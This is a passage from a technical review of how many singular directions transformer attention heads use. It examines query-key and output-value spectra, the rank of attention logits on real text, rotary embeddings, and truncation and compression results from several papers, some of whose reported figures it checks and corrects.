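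The decomposed matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$, approximates the attention logits less closely in some models than in others. Gemma 3 normalizes its queries and keys after computing them, so no single matrix gives its exact logits. Qwen2.5 adds biases to its queries and keys, which the product leaves out. Lee's Qwen model has the same omission, so it can't account for the whole difference between 31 percent of the head dimension in the 0.5B model and 55 percent in the 3B model.

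Qasim and colleagues count 136 heads in Gemma, which is its number of key-value heads. But each of the model's 34 layers has eight query heads, each with its own query-key product, for a total of 272 products. The results therefore cover at most half of these products, unless each point combines several.

If the low ranks are correct, model size can't be the main explanation for the differences between models. SmolLM2-135M and GPT-2 small have nearly the same number of parameters, but SmolLM2's mean is 42 percent of the random baseline and GPT-2's median is 94 percent. Differences in position encoding, key sharing or training could contribute to this gap. Some of it could also come from the methods used, because no model appears in both Lee's sample and that of Qasim and colleagues. Running both sets of code on the same model would show whether the methods give different results.

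In the two GPT-2 and Gemma analyses, the most extreme heads are in layer 0. Three of the 136 Gemma heads have a threshold rank of 10 or less, including one in layer 0 with a threshold rank of 1. Qasim and colleagues report near-rank-1 heads in layer 0 of all three models. They consider these heads consistent with attention sinks, a pattern in which a head places most of its attention on the first token regardless of that token's content. One strong singular direction would be enough to produce this pattern, but the spectrum is not sufficient evidence that a particular head behaves this way.

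### Output-value products

Few per-head measurements of effective rank exist for output-value products. Lee, Qasim and colleagues, and *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* all measured only query-key products. Researchers usually decompose $W_{OV}$ to interpret its directions and rarely count them.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) studies heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that help the model give a factual answer instead of repeating a false statement from the prompt. To see what a head writes, it multiplies the singular vectors of $W_{OV}$ by the model's embedding matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score for each vector. It then labels each vector's direction with the highest-scoring tokens. These tokens can show what a direction is about, but they don't show how much of the head's strength lies in other directions.

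Interpretability researchers applied the same technique to GPT-2 medium in 2022 and also plotted the spectrum of one output-value product. GPT-2 medium has a head dimension of 64 and a width of 1,024. The first few singular values fall quickly, and the rest decline roughly exponentially until the 64th. The researchers took this slow decline as some evidence that the head uses most of the space available to it.

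Readers objected to the first version of the plot because it included the 960 singular values that have to be zero. On a logarithmic scale, these made the other 64 look almost equal. The researchers replaced it with a plot of only those 64, in which the decline is easy to see.

A gently sloping straight line on a logarithmic plot can still represent substantial concentration. If the singular values fall exponentially by a factor of ten between the first direction and the 64th, the 90 percent threshold rank is 31 and the participation ratio is about 27. A random head of GPT-2 medium's shape would have a threshold rank of about 53 and a participation ratio of about 57. The head with exponential decay would therefore have some strength in every direction but be about half as spread out as the random one. A single spectrum without a table of values is not enough to determine where GPT-2 medium's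 heads actually fall.

The token lists were easier to interpret than the plot. In one head in layer 22, separate directions had lists about writing, recording, and newspapers. The list for a head's strongest direction often contained only the most common words in the vocabulary. Random Gaussian matrices produced no such themes, so the themes come from training. The technique had little success on query-key products, perhaps because many of them respond to grammar or position more than to topics.

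The readers' other objection concerned the directions themselves. When two singular values are equal, the decomposition doesn't determine the two directions individually. If $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2 = \sigma$, then

$$\sigma\,(u_1 v_1^\top + u_2 v_2^\top) = \sigma\,(u_1' v_1'^\top + u_2' v_2'^\top)$$

for any new pair that comes from rotating $u_1, u_2$ and $v_1, v_2$ by the same angle. When the values are merely close, a small change in the weights can mix the two directions. The researchers replied that the singular values in their corrected plot were far enough apart to avoid this. The problem is more serious for heads with flat spectra, such as most of GPT-2 small's query-key products. There, an analyst can trust the space that a group of similar directions spans, but shouldn't give much meaning to any one of them.

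Some indirect evidence about $W_{OV}$ comes from its factors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports the entropy measure for $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately in all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The averages are near the maximum of 64, although some heads fall well below it, particularly for $W_O$. Two factors with perfectly flat spectra always have a flat product. More generally, if $\kappa$ is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one, then

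$$\kappa(W_{OV}) \le \kappa(W_O)\,\kappa(W_V).$$

The typical output-value product in GPT-2 small is probably not dominated by a few directions, but the evidence is weak because outliers barely change the entropy of the unsquared singular values. Even if the singular values of $W_O$ fall off steeply, those of the product may not, because $W_V$ can compensate.

Measurements on whole layers reveal even less about individual heads. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* tracks the 99 percent threshold rank of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ in a 12-layer model over 30,000 training steps. The rank stays well above one, which rules out a complete collapse. But each matrix combines all the heads in a layer, so one head could lose most of its directions without much effect on the measured rank.

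Claims that attention heads have low rank therefore need to name the product and the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) states, in a table of matrix shapes with GPT-2 as the example, that trained heads have $d_h$ nonzero singular values but effective ranks "often far smaller". The measurements above support this for only a minority of GPT-2 small's query-key products. There are too few measurements of output-value products to tell whether it holds for them.

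### Rotary positions and normalization

Almost all the newer models here use rotary position embeddings, including four of Lee's five and all three that Qasim and colleagues measured. The query-key spectra of these models therefore describe the product only when the query and key are at the same position.

There is a limit on how the singular values can change at other distances. The nonzero singular values at distance $D$ are those of the small matrix $R_1 R_D R_2^\top$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the square matrices from the QR factorization. Their product is the absolute value of its determinant, and a rotation has determinant one. So

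$$\sigma_1 \sigma_2 \cdots \sigma_{d_h} = |\det R_1|\,|\det R_2|$$

at every distance. In the rebalanced toy head from the first section, for example, the two singular values multiply to 15 both before and after the quarter turn. Rotation therefore can't weaken or strengthen every direction at once, but it can make a spectrum steeper or flatter. A low threshold rank at distance zero may not carry over to a distance of ten tokens.

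Rotary embeddings also complicate the comparison between models. GPT-2 is the only one of Lee's models without them and the only one near the random baseline, so rotary embeddings may cause the lower ranks in the others. The small Pythia models are evidence against this being the complete explanation, because they use rotary embeddings and their participation ratios are still close to random. But they are only a partial test, since Pythia rotates just a quarter of the coordinates in each head.

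Normalization can affect the results for any of these models. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* shows how sensitive GPT-2 small's weights can be to it. The TransformerLens library, which many interpretability researchers use, folds the normalization weights into $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ by default when it loads a model. It also removes the mean from each head's output.

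The paper compares two scores for how closely pairs of heads are connected, before and after this preprocessing. The composition score, which depends on the heads' singular values, divides the size of the product of two heads' matrices by the sizes of the separate matrices. Only 18 of its top 60 pairs remained in the top 60 after preprocessing. The other score uses only the spaces that the weights span, not the singular values, and 57 of its top 60 pairs remained there.

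This comparison shows that preprocessing can substantially change how strength is distributed among directions, though it doesn't measure effective rank. Scores involving only query and key weights changed more than those involving only value and output weights, so the choice of preprocessing probably matters more for $W_{QK}$ than for $W_{OV}$.

### Strong directions that the text may not use

Even a correct spectrum describes only half of what determines a logit. The contribution of singular direction $k$ to the logit for a pair of tokens is

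$$\frac{\sigma_k\,(x_i^\top u_k)\,(v_k^\top x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

so it depends on the two residual vectors as well as on $\sigma_k$. If the residual vectors have no component along a strong direction, that direction does nothing.

In the toy head, the first direction holds 90 percent of the squared total and responds to $v_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1, 0)$ on the key side. An attended token with the residual vector $(1, -1, 2)$ has no component along $v_1$. With $(1, 1, 9)$ on the query side, $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ is 2, and all of it comes from the second, weaker direction. If every attended token had no component along $v_1$, the head would behave as if it had rank 1, and truncating to the strongest direction would remove the only direction it used.

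A strong direction can also have no effect even when the text activates it. If every token a head could attend to has the same component along $v_1$, the softmax cancels the first direction's contribution, just as it cancels a key bias.

A direction with a small singular value can still matter if the residual components along it are large. For example, a direction with a tenth of the top singular value contributes as much to the logit as the top direction when the product of its two residual components is ten times larger. The directions that make up the weakest 10 percent of the sum of squared singular values are therefore not necessarily the least important part of the head.

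For output-value products, the result also depends on where the head attends, because a direction can only pass on information present in the attended tokens. Spectra computed from the weights therefore show which directions a head could amplify across all possible inputs. The number of directions used on real text can be very different. For example, Lee's logits for passages from five books concentrate in far fewer directions than the query-key products do.

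## How many dimensions heads use on real text

If the residual vectors that a head receives occupy only part of the available space, a query-key product with a flat spectrum can still produce logits that vary in only a few ways. For a text of $L$ tokens, let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the residual vectors. Without rotary positions, the $L$ by $L$ matrix of logits is

$$Z = \frac{X W_{QK} X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

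If the rows of $X$ span only five dimensions, $Z$ has rank at most five, whatever the weights are. More generally, let $C = X^\top X / L$, which records how large the residual vectors are along each direction and how their components vary together. The nonzero singular values of $Z$ are those of

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{d_h}}\; C^{1/2}\, W_{QK}\, C^{1/2}.$$

The text therefore reshapes the spectrum much as normalization gains do, by stretching some directions and shrinking others on both sides of the product.

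The concentration compounds because this happens on both the query and key sides. For example, a head might have 64 equal singular values and read the same direction on both sides in each pair. If the residual vectors have uncorrelated components whose typical size along direction $k$ is $1/k$, it takes six of these directions to account for 90 percent of the vectors' total squared size. The singular values of the logits fall as $1/k^2$, so the first direction alone accounts for 92 percent of their sum of squares. The effect is weaker if the head pairs strong query directions with weak key directions.

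### Directions that the softmax ignores

Some of the variation in the logits has no effect on attention. Adding a constant $c_i$ to every logit in row $i$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by the same factor:

$$\frac{e^{Z_{ij}+c_i}}{\sum_m e^{Z_{im}+c_i}} = \frac{e^{c_i}\,e^{Z_{ij}}}{e^{c_i}\sum_m e^{Z_{im}}} = A_{ij}.$$

A singular direction therefore has no effect when every attended token has the same component along $v_k$, however large $\sigma_k$ is. Sanyal and colleagues base their score in *SVD-Attention* on the same argument. With rotary positions, the cancellation is exact only if the keys match after rotation.

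The singular values of the raw logits can be misleading about attention. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* gives an example with two logit matrices for 256 tokens, each with a single nonzero singular value of about 11.1. In one, every logit is 0.043, and the softmax spreads attention evenly over all the tokens. In the other, the only nonzero logit is a diagonal entry of about 11.1, and the corresponding token gives 99.6 percent of its attention to itself.

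Lee removes the irrelevant part by subtracting each row's mean from its logits before computing the spectrum. In terms of queries and keys, the result is

$$\tilde E_{ij} = Z_{ij} - \bar Z_i = \frac{q_i^\top (k_j - \bar k)}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $\bar k$ is the average key, so centering the rows is the same as centering the keys. Lee puts the maximum rank of $\tilde E$ at $d_h + 1$, but the centered keys still have only $d_h$ coordinates, so the maximum is really $d_h$.

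Centering the keys does not remove a component shared by all the queries. If that component is large, the queries all give higher scores to the same keys, which appears in $\tilde E$ as one strong direction that does affect attention. An attention sink would produce such a direction.

### Logits on passages from five books

Lee ran 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith through the five models whose weight spectra appear in the previous section, applying the rotation in the four that use rotary position embeddings. The table gives medians over all heads and texts, computed from the squared singular values of the centered logits.

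| Model | Head dimension | Top direction's share | 90% threshold rank | 99% threshold rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 72% | 2 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 43% | 8 | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128 | 42% | 11 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 128 | 41% | 11 | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 46% | 10 | 38 |

On real text, the 90 percent threshold rank is about 5 to 25 times lower than for the same models' weights, and it changes by at most one from book to book.

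The small number of tokens explains only part of this. If the queries and keys were independent Gaussian vectors, the earlier formula for the random baseline would apply with 256 in place of $d_{model}$. It gives a participation ratio of about 43 when the head dimension is 64, and 64 when the head dimension is 128. A spectrum with participation ratio $P$ needs at least $0.81P$ directions to reach 90 percent of its squared total, so random logits would need at least 35 directions in the first case and 52 in the second, far more than the measured values.

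GPT-2's especially low rank may come partly from its lack of rotary position embeddings. Tokens with identical residual vectors have identical keys in GPT-2, but a rotary model rotates each key according to its position, so even the keys of a uniform text would spread over several directions. The other four models differ from GPT-2 in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm the explanation.

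Lee argues that doubling the head dimension leaves the effective rank of the logits at 10 to 11. The two Llama models are the closest test of this. Their ranks are 8 and 11 at the 90 percent threshold, but at the 99 percent threshold they rise by 70 percent, from 23 to 39. The number of strongest directions may be nearly independent of head dimension, but the number of weaker ones is not.

Lee's definitions also average over all 256 tokens in each row, although these models prevent a token from attending to later ones. The models therefore never use almost half the logits in a full 256 by 256 matrix. A low-rank approximation of the whole matrix also approximates the logits they do use, but the shares in the table could change if the calculation included only those.

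*Spectral Degeneration* compared heads in GPT-2 by the stable rank of their attention weights on texts of 1,024 tokens. In a typical layer, the highest head's median was 4.2 times the lowest head's. These weights are measured after the softmax, so the ratio doesn't translate directly into a range for the logits, but it suggests that here too, a single median per model hides a lot of variation between heads.

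Lee conjectures from these results that a low effective rank of the logits is a universal property of natural language in trained transformers, and that it comes from the data rather than the attention weights. The head's own weights do seem to explain it poorly. But the embeddings and all the earlier layers have already processed the residual vectors, so these vectors reflect training as well as language. Repeating the measurement with shuffled words and with an untrained model would help separate the effects of language and training.

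### What ten directions leave out

Keeping 90 percent of the variance in the logits does not necessarily preserve 90 percent of the attention. Lee truncated the centered logits to their strongest 10, 20 or 40 directions, applied the softmax, and added up the absolute changes in the attention weights of each row. This error lies between 0 and 2, and half of it is the share of attention that moves to different tokens. The reported ranges cover the medians for the five models and five texts.

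| Directions kept | Average error per row | Error in the worst row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 to 0.46 | 0.90 to 1.31 |
| 20 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.16 to 0.39 |

Ten directions hold at least 90 percent of the variance in the median head of every model, but keeping only those ten puts 16 to 23 percent of the attention in an average row on the wrong tokens. In the worst row, roughly half or more is misplaced. The softmax causes this gap because it exponentiates errors in the logits. A logit that is too high by 0.7 doubles that token's weight relative to the others, even if the error is tiny compared with the total variance of the matrix. With 40 directions, the average misplaced share falls to between 3 and 7 percent, but 40 is 63 percent of the head dimension in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B.

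These errors are also close to the best case, because Lee used each passage's own singular directions. A projection chosen in advance would fit any one passage less well.

Lee proves an upper bound on the error in row $i$ when $r$ directions remain:

$$\sum_j \big|A_{ij} - A_{ij}^{(r)}\big| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{\sqrt L} \sum_{k>r} \sigma_k.$$

Here the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the centered logits, and $\beta$ is small when their singular vectors are spread evenly over the tokens. The median of $\beta$ was between 2.5 and 5.6 in the five models. The bound is valid, but it gives no reason to expect smaller errors in longer texts. Lee takes the $\sqrt L$ in the denominator to mean that the bound tightens as texts get longer, but the singular values of the logits also grow, roughly in proportion to $L$ if the statistics of the text stay the same.

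The available measurements on longer texts are more encouraging. Lee reports that the strength outside the leading directions did not grow between 64 and 1,024 tokens. *Spectral Degeneration* tracked the stable rank and effective rank of GPT-2's logit matrices on Wikipedia text and found that both stayed moderate as the text grew, instead of rising in proportion to its length. This second result is weakened by the fact that GPT-2's logit matrices can't exceed rank 64, so proportional growth would have to stop in any case. The paper also didn't center the logits, so a strong direction that the softmax ignores could have lowered both measures.

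### Whether a fixed projection could work

Lee concludes that the flat weight spectrum "rules out weight-based compression" and that an effective projection has to change with every context. This matters because a fixed projection would be the simplest way to shrink a model's stored keys.

The experiments don't establish that conclusion. Lee did not measure perplexity, the standard score for how well a model predicts text, and lists it as an open question. The effect on a head's output is also open, because it depends on the value vectors of the tokens that gain or lose attention. The effect on the whole model is open too, because errors from successive layers could cancel or accumulate.

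The other problem is that Lee counted the directions within each passage but didn't compare them between passages. If each of five books uses ten directions, they could be the same ten, and one fixed projection would serve all five books. They could also be fifty different directions, which would still fill less than half of a 128-dimensional head. The stable count from book to book doesn't show which is the case.

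An analyst can also build a fixed projection from text as well as weights, by collecting keys from a large sample of text, finding the directions in which they vary most, and using those directions for every later text. In the formula with $C$, this means averaging over many texts instead of using one. Such a projection may still work when $W_{QK}$ has a flat spectrum.

Loki, a method for speeding up attention, does this. Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, report that in several models with a head dimension of 128, including Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, about 80 directions on average capture 90 percent of the keys' variance. The directions seem to depend only slightly on which text collection Loki uses to find them. A fixed projection that keeps 90 percent of the variance could therefore drop roughly three eighths of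 the key dimensions, which is useful but far less than Lee's 10 or 11 directions would suggest.

Lee measured logits, while the figure of 80 is for keys alone. Concentration in the queries and keys can compound in the logits, which could explain the difference between 80 and 10 even if all texts used the same directions. In the example at the start of this section, this compounding lowers the threshold rank from six to one on a single text. Measuring both quantities on one passage and then on many would show how much of the difference comes from compounding and how much from texts using different directions.

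Direct plots of query and key spectra fall somewhere between these results. Serret and colleagues describe a moderate decay for Llama 3.2 1B, based on the abstract of one research paper. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a rapid decay for Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text. Its curves sum the spectra over heads, so they show the trend for a layer but not how much the heads differ. Neither description includes a threshold rank.

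Li and colleagues also tested how many directions are needed to identify the relevant tokens. For each prompt, their method computes two narrow matrices, with $r$ columns each, whose product approximates the logits. It uses these approximate logits to choose the most relevant tokens, then calculates exact attention over the chosen tokens and a few recent ones. The rank $r$ therefore affects which tokens the head can attend to, but not the final logits for those tokens.

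On prompts of about 4,000 tokens, with 256 chosen tokens and 16 recent ones, the Llama model scored 98.8 percent on a variable-tracking task at rank 16, compared with 99.0 percent for ordinary attention. At rank 8 it scored 56.8 percent with 256 chosen tokens and 100 percent with 1,024, so eight directions were enough to rank the relevant tokens near the top, but not precisely. On questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, rank 8 scored 79 percent and ordinary attention 82 percent. These results fit Lee's finding that a head uses few directions within one context, and the prompts were sixteen times as long as Lee's passages.

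The same paper compares methods on prompts of 128,000 tokens, again with the Llama model. On the ten tasks from the RULER benchmark, Loki averages 9 and InfiniGen, which also uses projections fixed in advance, averages 70. ShadowKV, which decomposes the keys of each prompt, averages 87, and Li and colleagues' own method averages 80. These results support a weaker version of Lee's conclusion, that adapting to the context helps. But Quest, which selects blocks of tokens without low-rank projection, averages 82, so the scores depend on much more than the choice of directions. InfiniGen's result shows that a fixed projection can retain much of the useful information, at least for choosing tokens.

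### The combined output of a layer's heads

The main measurement on the output side covers whole layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected ten million vectors from each of three places in a model: the summed output of all the heads in a layer, the output of the MLP that follows (which processes each token separately), and the residual stream. They subtracted the mean and computed Roy and Vetterli's entropy measure over plain singular values. With so many vectors, random data would score almost 100 percent of the model's width.

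The attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 percent of the model's width, and the other two about 90 percent. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,523 out of 4,096. Five samples of ten million tokens gave almost identical values. The paper's measurements from the middle layers of other models vary more, and the table gives them as percentages of each model's width.

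| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 59% | 85% | 49% |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row. They are generally also more concentrated than the residual stream, but the residual stream has the lower effective rank in Qwen3-8B on computer code and in Qwen3-4B.

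A test based on the model's predictions gave a lower figure than the entropy measure, which gives weak directions a lot of weight. Wang and colleagues replaced the attention output in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with zeros, then restored its singular directions from the strongest down. The strongest 39 percent recovered over 99 percent of the lost prediction quality. The same recovery took 95 percent of the directions for the MLP output and 97 percent for the residual stream.

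These numbers do not give the effective rank of any single $W_{OV}$. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer, and each can write to at most 128 dimensions, so together they could fill all 4,096. They can fall short if individual heads use few of their 128 dimensions, or if each head uses all 128 but different heads write to overlapping parts of the residual stream. Wang and colleagues consider overlap the intuitive explanation, but their measurement of the total doesn't distinguish between the two.

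They did divide the result between two stages of the computation. Let $H$ be the matrix of head outputs before the final projection, with one row per token and the heads side by side, and let $W^O$ be the layer's output matrix. The layer's output is then $HW^O$. For any unit direction $e$ in the residual stream, the variance of the output along $e$ is

$$\text{Var}(H W^O e) = \text{Var}(H\hat v)\,\|v\|^2, \qquad v = W^O e, \quad \hat v = v / \|v\|.$$

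The first factor measures how much the head outputs vary along the matching direction, and the second measures how much $W^O$ amplifies or shrinks that variation. The spectrum mostly follows the head outputs in the strongest output directions, but its decline among the weak directions comes mainly from $W^O$. $W^O$ also lowers the effective rank of the head outputs.

This division depends partly on the arbitrary split of each $W_{OV}$ between its two factors. An analyst could remove this ambiguity by giving each head's block of $W^O$ orthonormal rows and moving the remaining factor into $W_V$. Any remaining unevenness in $W^O$ would then come from overlap between heads.

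Interpretability researchers often train sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Many of these features are dead, meaning they never become active. Wang and colleagues found more dead features where the effective rank was lower, and they describe the correlation as strong but its cause as unresolved. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, about half of the 32,768 features in a standard autoencoder for attention outputs were dead. When they initialized the features within the 768 strongest directions of the activations, about four were dead, and the reconstruction error fell by 5 percent.

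## What happens when singular directions are removed

A spectrum shows how a head's strength is distributed across singular directions, but not how many of those directions the model can lose. In truncation experiments, researchers delete some of them, run the model again and compare its performance with the original's. The number they can remove without much loss in performance depends on how they choose the directions, and on which layer and product the directions come from.

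### The closest matrix and the closest logits

If the only goal is to stay close to the original matrix, the choice is simple. According to the Eckart-Young theorem, published in 1936, the best approximation of a matrix $M$ by a matrix $B$ of rank at most $r$ is the sum of $M$'s $r$ strongest singular directions. The squared error is the sum of the squared singular values left out:

$$\min_{\text{rank}(B)\le r}\ \sum_{i,j}(M_{ij}-B_{ij})^2 = \sum_{k>r}\sigma_k^2.$$

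In the toy head from the first section, removing the weaker direction of $W_{QK}$ leaves a squared error of 5 out of a total of 50, which is the smallest error any rank-1 matrix can achieve.

The theorem weights every possible input equally, but a head only receives the residual vectors that text produces. Suppose a query-key product has two singular directions with strengths 3 and 1, and the residual vectors on both the query and key sides typically have size 1 along the first direction and 4 along the second. The first direction then typically contributes $3 \times 1 \times 1 = 3$ to a logit, and the second contributes $1 \times 4 \times 4 = 16$. Keeping only the first direction preserves 90 percent of the matrix's squared strength but about 3 percent of the squared logits.

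Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A3*, derived the rank-$r$ product that minimizes the squared error in the logits instead. If $C$ is the matrix from the previous section that records how large the residual vectors are in each direction, computed on sample text, the solution is

$$\widetilde W_{QK} = C^{-1/2}\,\big[\,C^{1/2}\, W_{QK}\, C^{1/2}\,\big]_r\, C^{-1/2},$$

where $[\cdot]_r$ means keeping the $r$ strongest singular directions. The formula stretches the product according to the text, truncates it, and then undoes the stretching. In the example, the stretched product has singular values of 3 and 16, so it keeps the direction that plain truncation would drop.

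The truncation with the smallest logit error may not preserve performance best. The formula includes shifts that the softmax cancels, though centering the keys before computing the key-side $C$ would fix this. It also doesn't account for whether later layers use what the head writes, which can only be tested by running the truncated model.

### Scoring directions by how much tokens vary

In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal and colleagues keep the singular directions of $W_{QK}$ itself but rank them differently. They run a small sample of inputs through the model and measure how much the tokens in each input vary along $u_k$, the query-side vector, and $v_k$, the key-side vector. Each direction's score is its singular value times the geometric mean of the two variances:

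$$I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{\text{Var}(x^\top u_k)\ \text{Var}(x^\top v_k)}.$$

Each head then keeps the fewest directions whose scores add up to at least $1-\epsilon$ of the total. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, for example, the discarded directions account for at most 30 percent of the total score.

The score leaves out one part of a direction's effect on attention. Let $a$ be the query token's component along $u_k$ and $b$ the key token's component along $v_k$, and split each into its average and its deviation from the average, $a = \bar a + a'$ and $b = \bar b + b'$. The direction's contribution to the logit is then proportional to

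$$\sigma_k\, a b = \sigma_k\,(\bar a \bar b + a' \bar b + \bar a b' + a' b').$$

The first two terms are the same for every attended token, so the softmax cancels them. The other two both affect attention, but $I_k$ measures only the last one. If every query has a component of 1 and the keys have components of 0 or 3, a direction with $\sigma_k/\sqrt{d_h} = 1$ gives the tokens with component 3 about 20 times the weight of those with component 0, yet $I_k$ is zero. An attention sink could work this way. Replacing the query-side variance with the average of $a^2$ would include the third term.

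A second weakness is that when singular values are nearly equal, the individual directions are poorly determined, so their scores are partly arbitrary. The formula in *A3* avoids this because it isn't restricted to the original singular directions.

The score still performs much better than singular values alone on some tasks. The clearest results come from RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model with a head dimension of 64 and no rotary position embeddings. Sanyal and colleagues tested it on SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA, two datasets that require finding the answer to a question in a passage. They report F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100.

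On SQuAD 2.0, the original model scores 83.01. Truncating the heads in layers 8 to 11, counting from zero, to an average of 49, 38 or 29 query-key directions per head gives scores of 83.24, 83.09 and 82.85. The smallest of these settings removes more than half of the directions in those layers and lowers the score by 0.16 points.

On NewsQA, the original model scores 70.81. Removing directions from layers 4 to 7 with $\epsilon = 0.3$ lowers the score to 59.77 when directions are ranked by $I_k$, and to 20.73 when they are ranked by singular value alone, even though the second method keeps about ten more directions per head. So in these layers, some directions with small singular values are essential to the task, and some with large ones contribute very little. The advantage of ranking by $I_k$ is much smaller in layers 6 to 8 of ViT-B, an image classifier, where it is 0.1 points of accuracy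 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.74 at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

### How the layers were chosen

Sanyal and colleagues report most of their results for groups of layers that they flag as redundant. They find these groups in the early to middle layers for image classification, sentiment classification and text generation, and in the late layers for extracting answers and labeling the pixels of an image. They argue that these flags can be used to predict where truncation is safe. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, truncating the flagged layers of two question-answering models lowers F1 by at most 1.75 points, while truncating other layers lowers it by up to 50. For MiniLM, a smaller model, the NewsQA score is 55.58 after truncating the flagged layers and 5.94 after truncating the same number of other layers.

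This is a prediction only if the flags come from the scores and not from the accuracy of the truncated model. The paper gives no explicit rule for turning scores into flags, and the ViT-B results suggest that accuracy played a part. The table shows the effect of truncating three layers at a time with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The original model's accuracy is 81.08 percent. The number of directions kept is estimated from the saving in computation. For any three layers, the calculations that truncation can shrink make up about 4.5 percent of ViT-B's arithmetic, so a saving of 0.76 percent means about 17 percent of the directions were removed.

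| Layers truncated | Computation saved | Directions kept per head, of 64 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2.47% | about 29 | 77.22% |
| 3 to 5 | 1.09% | about 49 | 77.92% |
| 6 to 8 (flagged) | 0.76% | about 53 | 77.94% |
| 9 to 11 | 0.62% | about 55 | 71.63% |

By its own measure, the method finds the most redundancy in layers 0 to 2, where it drops more than three times as many directions as in the flagged layers. The flagged group stands out for its accuracy, but it is only 0.02 points more accurate than layers 3 to 5, which save 43 percent more computation. Sanyal and colleagues nevertheless say the flagged group has the best trade-off between accuracy and computation.

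The number of directions dropped is also a poor predictor of the damage. Dropping about 9 of 64 directions in layers 9 to 11 worsens the result by 9.45 points, while dropping about 35 in layers 0 to 2 worsens it by 3.86. Flagged and unflagged layers compared at the same $\epsilon$ therefore have different ranks after truncation.

The reported savings for DistilBERT, a six-layer model tested on sentiment classification, appear to contain an error. Truncating layers 0 and 1 saves 1.79 percent of the computation, but the reported saving for layers 0 to 2, the flagged group, is only 0.83 percent. Truncating another layer can't reduce the saving. Subtracting the figures for layers 0 and 1 and for layers 2 and 3 from the total for all six layers leaves exactly 0.83 percent, so this number probably belongs to layers 4 and 5.

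Whatever the flagging rule was, the differences between layers seem to be real and stable. Sanyal and colleagues also took a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD 2.0, chose its directions using SQuAD examples, and tested it on NewsQA. The order of the three layer groups stayed the same:

| Layers truncated, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 | F1 on NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.01 | 57.95 |
| 0 to 3 | 77.06 | 51.55 |
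| 4 to 7 | 52.23 | 25.87 |
| 8 to 11 | 82.85 | 56.25 |

The order also stayed the same when the sample size varied from 100 to 19,548 examples. A small sample is therefore enough to choose directions, and a small test set might be enough to find the layers that tolerate truncation.

Large differences of this kind were already known for whole heads. In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig, and separately Voita and colleagues, found that trained transformers could lose many heads with little effect on performance. Removing whole heads can't show how many directions the remaining ones need. As Sanyal and colleagues point out, a head the model needs may still have many directions that no token varies along.

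### Larger losses, and the problem with rotary models

Truncating the flagged layers sometimes lowers performance noticeably. ViT-B loses 3.14 points at $\epsilon = 0.1$, although its flagged heads keep most of their directions. It loses only another 1.08 points when $\epsilon$ is raised to 0.3. Removing the least important directions should do the least damage, so part of the initial loss may come from replacing the weights, regardless of how many directions are dropped. For example, ViT-B adds biases to its queries and keys, and the formula for the replacement weights has no term for them. Running the procedure with $\epsilon = 0$, which drops nothing, would measure any such fixed loss.

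Truncated Llama-2-7B can predict text nearly as well as before and still generate noticeably different answers. Truncating the flagged layers, 8 to 11, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ raises perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to 5.58 and lowers accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 45.30 to 44.65 percent. Truncating layers 4 to 7 instead gives a perplexity of 8.11 and an accuracy of 40.85 percent. But on TruthfulQA, where the model writes its own answers, truncating layers 8 to 11 lowers the overlap with the reference answers from 0.536 to 0.495 (almost 8 percent).

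The Llama results also have a problem specific to rotary position embeddings. Sanyal and colleagues replace the query and key weights with factors built from the singular directions of $W_{QK}$, then apply the usual rotation. The new factors put the queries and keys in different coordinates, but the rotation still acts on the same fixed pairs. When the query and key are at different positions, the logits would generally change even if the head kept all 128 directions. In the first section's toy head, two pairs of factors with the same $W_{QK}$ likewise gave different products after a quarter turn.

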